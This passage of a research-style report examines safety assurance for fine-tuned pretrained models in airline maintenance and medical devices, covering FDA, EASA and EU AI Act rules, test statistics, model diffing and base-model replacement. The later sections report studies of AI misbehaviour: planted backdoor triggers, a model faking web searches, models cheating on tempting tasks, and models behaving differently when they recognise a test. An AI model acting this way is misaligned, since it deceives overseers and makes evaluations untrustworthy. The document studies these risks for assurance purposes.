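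In parallel, two industry bodies, the European EUROCAE and the American SAE, are writing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for developing and approving safety-related aviation products that contain machine learning. In June 2026, ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed the standard's publication as planned for the end of the year.

### Medical devices: naming the pretraining data

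The US Food and Drug Administration asks about the base model more directly. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, it asks manufacturers whether they used a pretrained model. If they did, it asks them to name the data set used for pretraining and explain how they obtained the model. It also asks where their development data came from, how they collected and labelled them, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how they kept the test data independent.

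For many image-based devices, the manufacturer can easily name the data the base model was pretrained on. If it was ImageNet, a reviewer can look up what that dataset contains, which can help in finding faults. Salman and colleagues found the yellow-circle fault partly because they knew that ImageNet has a class for tennis balls.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a commercial language model to sort eye-clinic referral letters by urgency. It can describe its 24,000 letters in as much detail as the department can describe its reports. But if asked to name the pretraining data set, it can only repeat the provider's phrase about publicly available web data, which doesn't identify anything a reviewer could look up.

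In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that addresses this difficulty, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency took comments on it until 19 October. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper. At about that time, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA is asking before it has much experience with such products.

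The paper states that a third-party foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose base model, can affect a device's safety. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the model may influence features including when the device refuses to answer, its content policies, its output format and version control. The manufacturer may have little access to information about any of them. Fine-tuning can also disturb these features, so the list is relevant both to what the base model brings with it and to the fourth premise, that fine-tuning does no harm elsewhere.

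### What a master file could and could not settle

The FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File as a remedy. The agency already accepts master files from suppliers of materials and components who want to keep a formula secret from their customers. The supplier sends the confidential information to the FDA and authorises a device manufacturer to refer to it. The FDA's reviewer can then read the file alongside the manufacturer's application without showing it to the manufacturer.

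As HLTH (2026) describes it, the file for a foundation model might contain the training methods, known limitations, safety measures and healthcare-specific evaluations. One file could support many devices built on the same model. But filing it would not authorise the model for any use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that each device manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

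This would let someone compare the provider's information with the manufacturer's. Suppose the file records that the base model handles handwritten notes badly after scanning software has converted them to text, and the eye clinic receives many handwritten letters. The manufacturer might not think to test these separately, but the FDA's reviewer could ask for that test, even without revealing why.

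A master file would be less helpful to the manufacturer's own assurance case. Only the regulator could check that the provider's assumptions matched the manufacturer's, so the manufacturer would sign an argument without having read its most important evidence. If a fault appeared after approval, the manufacturer would also have to investigate it without that evidence.

The claims the file could support depend on what the provider puts in it. "Training methods" need not include the training data. To support a claim that the base model lacks some capability, the file would have to include the results of filtering and relearning tests. To assess relevance, the reviewer would need at least a breakdown of the medical text by speciality, language and date. Even complete records would not rule out a few hundred corrupted documents in the training data. Because the scheme would be voluntary, a provider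 with thousands of customers outside medicine could decide that taking part was not worth the effort.

The file would also have to match the model in service. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to a third-party model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The options range from recording a change in the manufacturer's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A manufacturer might use a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes certain future changes and how it will test them.

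Such a plan suits changes that the manufacturer makes itself. It cannot describe a provider's future changes to the model, but it can commit the manufacturer to a response. The eye-letter company could run the same 500 letters through the model every night and switch to manual sorting if more than a set number changed class. This test would miss an update that changed only how the model classifies letters unlike those 500. An integrator that holds the weights and checks their hash does not have this problem.

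### The EU AI Act: which training data count

In the AI Act, "provider" means both the company that supplies a general-purpose model and the integrator that puts an AI system on the market. Most of the data requirements apply to the integrator, and only if its system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists AI-based safety components of products as high-risk uses. A medical device can also qualify if EU law requires an outside body to assess it.

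Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The integrator must also record where the data came from, look for bias and identify gaps. These criteria resemble those of AMLAS, and the eye-letter company could apply all of them to its letters.

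It is unclear whether the data requirements in Article 10 of the EU AI Act also apply to pretraining data. The Act defines training data as data used to train an AI system by fitting its learnable parameters. Pretraining fits the same parameters that fine-tuning later adjusts, so a literal reading includes pretraining data. On that reading, no integrator could show by itself that a model pretrained on the web complied. But Article 10's requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, which did not exist when the model's provider collected the pretraining text. This favours a narrower reading, in which the requirements cover only the data the integrator chose for its own system.

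The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, allow an integrator to rely on third parties that verify data governance and the integrity of data sets. An independent body could therefore, in principle, inspect a provider's pretraining data and certify its findings to every integrator. But it would find it as hard as anyone else to decide whether trillions of words are "relevant" to sorting eye letters.

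Other articles refer to pretrained models directly. An integrator must describe in its technical documentation any third-party pretrained systems or tools and how it used or modified them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks, including, where appropriate, through measures against model poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of pretrained components used in training. Of the rules discussed here, this one recognizes the third premise most clearly. An integrator could not meet this requirement by pointing to well-curated fine-tuning data. But the words "where appropriate" make it arguable when these measures are required, and the Act does not explain how to detect a trigger that nobody has found. The integrator must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which bears on the fourth premise. It is easy to foresee that users will type questions about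 other subjects into a text box like version B's.

### What the AI Act makes providers disclose

Article 25 requires the integrator of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the integrator needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of many free and open-source components are exempt from this duty, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Trade-secret protection limits what a supplier must share. An integrator that downloads open weights may have no contract with the provider beyond a standard licence, and a small company is in a weak position to negotiate with one of the few large providers.

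Article 53 applies to the provider of a general-purpose model whether or not an integrator asks for help. The provider must give integrators documentation on the model's capabilities and limits, the type and origin of its training data, and how the data were curated. It must also keep a fuller record for the authorities, covering how much data it used, how it selected the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. Providers of most free and open-source models are exempt from both requirements.

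All providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Commission's template, larger companies list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they collected from each. The department could check whether the list includes the website where the US aviation authority publishes defect reports. If it does, the department should treat those reports as contaminated and test version A on other reports. If it doesn't, the provider may still have collected them, since the other 90% of domains need not appear. The department also cannot tell from a list of domains whether the text is accurate or which aircraft it covers.

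Like the FDA's master-file idea, the split between the two records lets a public authority learn more about the pretraining data than the integrator can. But a master file would go to the agency that reviews the device, whereas in the EU, the provider's fuller record is for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. A separate organisation, called a notified body, assesses the medical device and could therefore approve it without seeing the record.

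Fine-tuning rarely moves these duties to the integrator. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. For a model of a given size, computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. If the provider trained on three trillion words, the department would have to process about a trillion to reach the threshold. Its reports contain about 2.4 million words, so it would need more than 400,000 passes through them. Even above the threshold, an integrator would have to document only its own modification, including the new training data, and the original provider would still have to document the pretraining data.

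The department or the eye-letter company can still become fully responsible for a high-risk *system*. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose counts as the provider of the resulting system. The original supplier must then cooperate, unless it had clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one.

Obligations for providers of general-purpose models, including the disclosure duties, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as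 those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices and certain other products.

Article 10 may never apply to medical devices in its present form. The omnibus allows the Commission to limit the AI Act where a sector's own law has similar requirements for AI, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Aviation already works through its own rules. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 10 and 15, so the airline's duties will depend on how EASA writes those articles into aviation rules.

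### How the premises fare

| Premise | EASA's 2024 paper | FDA's 2025 draft and 2026 discussion paper | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning data are adequate | Checked in detail | Checked | Checked |
| They determine behaviour on the task | Not assumed: applicants test the finished model and analyse the base model | Not assumed: manufacturers test the device and name the pretraining data | Not assumed: integrators must show accuracy and robustness |
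| Nothing else from pretraining can become active | Applicants prepare to deactivate unused functions | Largely open, though master files might help | Measures against poisoned pretrained components, where appropriate |
| Fine-tuning does no harm elsewhere | Largely open outside the operating domain | Open, with questions about what the base model influences | Covered by the duty to assess foreseeable misuse |

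The requirements are most detailed for the first premise, where the integrator has its own evidence, and vaguest for the third, where it has the least evidence. An integrator could therefore meet most of the detailed data requirements and still be able to show little about the base model.

A voluntary German scheme, the AI assessment catalogue first published by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS in 2021, goes further and applies its data checks to pretraining data as well as to the integrator's own. This closes the gap in principle, and a manufacturer whose base model was pretrained on a published image collection could comply. But an auditor who applied the catalogue strictly would have to fail every integrator that uses a commercial language model with undisclosed pretraining data, however good the integrator's fine-tuning data and test results. To pass any of them, the auditor would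 have to decide which other evidence could replace the missing checks.

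## A narrower argument, worked through for one system

The maintenance department cannot check the pretraining data, so its assurance case has to combine the fine-tuning data with other kinds of evidence. How much each kind has to prove depends on how the airline uses the model's output.

Suppose the department uses version A, the classifier, only to decide how soon an engineer reads each defect report. Engineers read a report at once if version A puts it in the most urgent class, "repair before the next flight", and within 24 hours otherwise. A simple rule also sends a report straight to an engineer if it mentions smoke, fuel or an aircraft type missing from the fine-tuning data. Engineers still read every report and decide on every repair, but they see urgent reports sooner.

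The main concern is that version A could put an urgent report in one of the other three classes, a mistake this section calls a dangerous miss. The aircraft may then keep flying for up to a day before an engineer sees the report. The top claim is that version A is acceptably safe for this use with the airline's current fleet. It depends on five smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
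|---|---|---|---|
| Version A classifies the common kinds of report well | Checked fine-tuning data, plus tests on each kind | The labels reflect how urgent the defects really were | A mistake that many labels share |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 reports lead to a dangerous miss | 3,000 new reports without one | The tests are independent and resemble future reports | A change in the fleet, the form or the staff |
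| No other capability of the base model can reach a user | The four-class output layer and an inspection of the software | The installed software is the software that engineers inspected | An update that displays generated text |
| A wrong class delays an engineer by at most a day | Records of when engineers read each report | Engineers judge the report for themselves | A backlog, or hurried reading of "minor" reports |
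| The base model contains no hidden trigger | The provider's records, or an entry that they are missing | The records are complete | Corrupted documents from a source the provider trusted |

### What the fine-tuning data add to the tests

The fine-tuning data can support a claim about the 60 common combinations of aircraft system, flight phase and reporting style, which have about 320 examples each.

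From tests alone, the department could conclude much less about any one combination. Of 3,000 new reports, about 2,400 would belong to the common combinations, with about 40 in each. Forty correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. The training examples don't lower that figure, but they give the department a reason to think that the 40 correct answers were not luck. It would have a further reason if classifiers built on several other base models agreed with version A on these reports.

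Both kinds of evidence are weak for the 180 rare combinations, because training examples and tests drawn from real use are both scarcest there. These combinations would supply about 600 of the 3,000 test reports, or three or four each, and only about 12 of the 600 would be urgent. The department should therefore make no claim about version A's accuracy on the rare combinations and rely on engineers reading every report within a day.

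Even the claim about common reports assumes that the labels are right. Version A learned from the engineers' labels, and engineers also decide the correct answers in the test. If they habitually underrate slow hydraulic leaks, version A will do the same and the test won't count it as a miss. The department should take the correct class from mechanics' inspection findings where the airline has records of them.

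### What a clean test record supports

The best test reports are the ones version A would receive in service. For a few months, the department can have version A classify every new report without showing anyone the results. Engineers who did not help develop version A classify the same reports, since Hodge and colleagues require independent testers.

Let *p* be the probability that a report leads to a dangerous miss. If the reports are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous miss in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

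(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Reports without a dangerous miss | 95% upper bound | Time needed at 40 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 8 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 75 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Just over two years |

The airline receives about 14,600 reports a year, so a clean record over 3,000 reports, which is compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000, is compatible with about 15 dangerous misses a year. Only about 60 of the 3,000 reports would be urgent, so version A could be missing one urgent defect in 20. The assurance case should give both figures, which express the same result. Whether 15 misses a year is acceptable depends partly on how long urgent reports wait at present.

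One dangerous miss in the 3,000 reports would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 630. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the department would need about 4,740 reports with only that one miss. It has to decide in advance when it will extend a test, because extending only the tests that go badly makes the bound too optimistic. If the department retrains version A to correct the miss, it has a new model, and it can no longer use the report that exposed the fault as an independent test.

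Repeated reports of the same fault also weaken the result. If each fault appears three times on average, 3,000 reports may be worth only about 1,000 independent ones. The bound would then be 1 in 330. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deals with a similar problem by asking each test question in six wordings and counting the six as one independent item.

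### Reports outside the sample

If drone damage appears in one report in 10,000, the chance that 3,000 test reports contain no example is (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If one example did appear and version A classified it correctly, that single success would be compatible with version A failing on up to 95% of such reports.

The bound also depends on the mix of reports. Suppose version A makes a dangerous miss on 0.05% of reports about most aircraft but on 2% of reports about one type that the airline has just started to fly. While that type accounts for 1% of reports, the overall rate is about 0.07%, which meets the requirement. If the airline buys more of these aircraft and their share of reports rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 0.44%. Neither the model nor the right answer to any report has changed. Hodge and colleagues call this kind of change covariate shift.

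No number of ordinary reports gives a useful bound for a hidden trigger, because an attacker decides when a report will contain it.

OpenAI has tried testing on real use at a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

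The largest error for one model, GPT-5.4, was much worse. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies it would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live system. The department should therefore pass its test reports through the same form and software it will use in service. If the live system cuts off long reports and the test system does not, the bound applies to a different system from the one the department will use.

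Williams and colleagues also warn that their predictions hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Limits built into the product

Some claims can cover every possible report because they depend on the product's design. The main example is that Version A's output layer can produce only four classes, which keeps the base model's other capabilities from reaching a user and removes most of the concern about fine-tuning's side effects. An engineer can confirm this limit by checking the size of one matrix and reading the short program that displays the class.

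*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach for vehicles, drones and robots that contain large pretrained models. It argues that a model's good benchmark results do not establish that the whole system is safe. Engineers should instead specify what the model may output and under what conditions the output is reliable, then check it independently. When those conditions do not hold, the component should report that it cannot give a reliable output.

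Version A has no such answer. It picks one of the four classes even if the report is blank or in a language the airline doesn't use. The surrounding software therefore has to check the length, language and aircraft type of each report and send anything unusual to an engineer.

The protection against a wrong class, including one caused by a hidden trigger, is the rule that an engineer reads every report within a day. The rule applies whether or not anyone has found the trigger, but it relies on people, and an engineer who sees "keep under observation" beside a report may read it less carefully. The department can avoid this by hiding version A's class until the engineer has recorded a judgement.

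Hiding the class also turns ordinary use into further testing. A dangerous miss can occur only in a report that version A does not mark as most urgent, and for each of these the department gets an independent judgement to compare with version A's. After two years without a dangerous miss, the department could lower its bound to about 1 in 10,000, if the fleet, the form and the model had stayed the same.

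### Recording what is missing

The department should ask the provider where the pretraining data came from, whether the data included public defect reports, how the provider looked for planted triggers, and how it will announce changes. If the provider answers, the department can cite the answers as evidence and list the assumptions behind them.

If it doesn't, the claim should stay in the assurance case, marked as unsupported, with the reason for going ahead anyway. For version A, the entry might be: "We have no evidence that the base model is free of hidden triggers. A trigger could delay an engineer's reading by up to 24 hours. The head of maintenance accepts this risk for the present use." Keeping the claim in the case allows a reviewer to disagree with that judgement.

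The entry also gives a reason to reconsider if the airline later lets version A schedule repairs without an engineer. A trigger could then leave a dangerous defect in place for weeks, so the missing evidence would matter far more.

### Why version B loses most of the argument

Neither a limit on outputs nor an engineer's review protects the users of version B, because a mechanic reads its free-text advice immediately.

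A failure rate is also harder to establish. Somebody has to judge every answer, and at ten minutes each, 3,000 answers would take 500 hours. The archive lacks follow-up questions. The department could collect them in a trial where engineers answer the mechanics and version B's answers stay hidden, but mechanics might ask different questions once they were reading version B's advice.

The remaining tests measure how fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour on other subjects. The most direct is to ask the base model and version B the same questions and compare the answers. Small differences mean little by themselves, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model to measure the noise. Kaplan also reports the smallest change that the comparison would detect 80%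 of the time, so that readers can tell how large a change it could have missed when it finds none.

In Kaplan's experiments, one set of 30 questions in six wordings could detect a change of about 3 percentage points in the best case and 11 in the worst. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. If the department could detect an 8-point change with 30 questions, it would need 480 to detect a 2-point change.

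Test results can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned a model with nine billion parameters on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The questions tested whether each model would turn down resources or influence that its task did not require. When both models reasoned before answering, the one trained on harmful advice gave acceptable answers 1.2 percentage points less often, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. If the department tested version B with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money, the test results would no longer apply.

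Kaplan's main comparison isolates the effect of harmful content. The department wants to know the total effect of its own fine-tuning, so it should compare version B with the unmodified base model. Worse answers may also come from lost competence, so Domingues and colleagues score coherence, general ability and refusals separately from misbehaviour.

### Searching for changes nobody predicted

A list of questions can reveal only the faults that somebody thought to ask about, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out. Model diffing is a group of methods that look for systematic differences between two models without such a list. Many of them look for internal changes that fine-tuning made. Researchers run the same text *x* through both models and subtract the base model's activations *h*(*x*) from the fine-tuned model's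 *h*′(*x*):

*d*(*x*) = *h*′(*x*) − *h*(*x*)

They then try to describe these differences as combinations of a few recurring directions and examine the text in which each direction is strongest. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in such differences.

A related tool, the crosscoder, learns one shared set of directions for both models, but earlier versions struggled when fine-tuning had changed only a small part of the model's behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tool to prioritise directions that differ between the models. The paper tests it on ten models of one to nine billion parameters that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by teaching them false facts or making them broadly misaligned. In these models, the method found directions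 that caused the new behaviour.

Other methods compare the two models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses the probabilities the models give each possible next token, which can reveal a change even on text unrelated to the new behaviour. Kempf and colleagues found that using a language model to describe the output differences in words worked about as well as a method based on internal features. This is useful for an integrator that has no access to the weights.

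Researchers who find a feature in a fine-tuned model may find it hard to tell whether fine-tuning created it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a remedy in which researchers train the feature-finding tool in stages, changing the model and the text separately.

Model diffing also misses anything from pretraining that fine-tuning left unchanged, such as a hidden trigger or content from another aircraft's repair manual. Both models respond to it in the same way, so the subtraction removes it. Model diffing can therefore help to show whether fine-tuning did harm elsewhere, but it cannot show that nothing remains from pretraining.

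### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of behavioural tests of version B is that a model may behave differently when a question looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked a model to decide whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, but also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

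Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

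*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, compared with 57% for the earlier Fable 5.1. When the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell to 7%, while Fable 5.1's changed little, to 53%.

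*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on how awareness affects behaviour as mixed, so the department cannot correct for awareness by assuming that test results are always too good. It also cannot rely on asking version B whether it noticed the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the answer would not reveal whether the model had recognised the test while answering the original question.

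Developers have not settled the matter either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own review found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. It objects that the company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. Monitoring version B in service may not fully make up for weak tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

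Version A largely avoids this problem because its test reports arrive through the same queue as real ones, with nothing to tell them apart. Testing version B with real questions helps in the same way. When Williams and colleagues built their tests from real conversations, the model identified only 5.1% of them as tests. But the questions that worry the department most, such as how to silence a warning, are rare in real use. Engineers would have to write them, and a model is most likely to recognise questions written for this purpose as tests.

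The department could recover much of the argument by restricting version B to choosing one of the airline's 2,400 approved maintenance tasks and displaying the written procedure unchanged. Version B could still choose the wrong task, but it could not invent a repair or quote a manual for another operator's aircraft. It would be a classifier with 2,400 permitted outputs, so the department could count its mistakes as it does for version A.

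### When the provider replaces the base model

The department may have to change its base model, for instance because the provider stops supporting it or corrects a security fault. An integrator that uses a hosted model may not know that the model has changed. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

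*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to update a safety case without starting again. Developers first go through the case and build monitors for the assumptions that could become false. If a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, for example, a monitor should detect other voices. When a monitor raises an alert, or the developers want to change the model, people who understand the case work out which parts are affected and record their reasoning in a change impact report. The developers then retrain the model if necessary and repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS. Sometimes they can restrict the system's use instead of retraining the model.

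This works well for changes in the airline. If the airline buys a new type of aircraft, the rule that sends reports about unfamiliar types to an engineer is already a restriction of this kind. The rule can stay in place until the department has enough reports to retrain version A.

A new base model is a harder case. Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need new evidence about old data or about the "frozen" parts of a model, which retraining leaves unchanged. When the provider replaces the base model, the old data stay the same, but the part the department might have frozen changes.

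| Evidence for version A | After the base model changes |
|---|---|
| Checked reports and labels | Still valid |
| Tests of whether there are enough examples | Repeat, because another base model may need more examples or different ones |
| No dangerous miss in 3,000 reports | No longer valid, but the labelled reports may be reusable |
| Four permitted outputs | Still valid after an inspection of the new output layer |
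| An engineer reads every report within a day | Still valid |
| The provider's answers about pretraining | Ask again |
| A monitor for unfamiliar reports | Rebuild if it uses the base model's internal descriptions |

Reusing the labelled test reports saves the most time, because they took 75 days to collect and a successor to version A can classify all 3,000 in minutes. They can be reused only if they have stayed private, since the new model's pretraining data may be more recent than the reports and could otherwise include them. The department must also not have used them in its own training or to choose between base models.

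Suppose the department tried 20 base models, each of which produced a classifier with a true rate of 1 dangerous miss in 1,000 reports. Each classifier would have about a 5% chance of making no dangerous misses on the 3,000 reports, so there would be about a 64% chance that at least one made none by luck. The department should therefore choose the base model with its internal test data and use the 3,000 reports only to test the classifier built from that model.

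It can also compare the old and new classifiers report by report. If they disagree on 5% of the 3,000, engineers have 150 reports to recheck, which would quickly show whether the new model has trouble with a particular aircraft system or maintenance base. This comparison would not reveal mistakes that both models make.

For version B, the department can reuse little besides the checked reports and advice. A new base model will word its answers differently, so engineers cannot simply rely on their earlier judgements and may have to spend another 500 hours reading. The department would also have to repeat the comparison with the base model and the model diffing, because both describe changes from a model no longer in use.

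Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partial assurance of models trained in stages. The department would therefore have to make its own case for each piece of evidence it carries over. If it holds the old weights, it can keep version A in service while it does this. With a hosted model, the provider may make the change before the airline has written the impact report.
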